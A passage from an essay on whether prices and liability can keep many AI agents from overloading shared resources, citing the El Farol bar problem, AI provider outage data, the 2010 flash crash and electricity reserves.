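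Some evidence supports this view. In Hirth's simulations, batteries spread out on their own once prices responded to them. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites research on a classic problem in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. In that research, changing the rewards led simple learning programs to share the bar fairly and efficiently.

Dependence on shared models may also be lower than the experiments imply. *AIDA* (2026), a register of 5,868 outages at AI providers, compares the outages with automated trading on two cryptocurrency networks. Existing trading programs ran as usual during outages, but on one of the networks about a quarter fewer new programs were created when OpenAI's service was down. These traders evidently used AI to write their programs but not to run them. Human investors may rely on AI more directly. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language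 Models* (2026) cites a study in which share trading dropped markedly during ChatGPT outages.

Prices can coordinate agents only if they reflect crowding when the agents decide. A fixed overnight tariff doesn't, and neither does a free service. Even a price that updates continuously can fail if agents ignore it. In May 2010 the E-mini futures contract had a continuous public price, but a fund's automated program sold without regard to it.

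Liability works best when one party is clearly at fault. US prosecutors charged the British trader whose orders had contributed to the crash, but almost five years later. The mutual fund's program had simply followed an instruction to sell. Compensation for damage from herding is even harder to win. Suppose 200 companies' agents each add an equal share to an overload that costs the public £10 million. Each company's share is £50,000, which may be less than the cost of proving it in court, and each can argue that its agent would have done no harm alone.

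The sceptic is therefore probably right about resources with a single owner who can charge for them or refuse requests, particularly when an overload only delays work. The sceptic's argument is weaker where a failure spreads within seconds and harms people who never used the agents. The electricity industry has prices, contracts and courts, but NESO still has to pay for reserves that respond before any of these can take effect.
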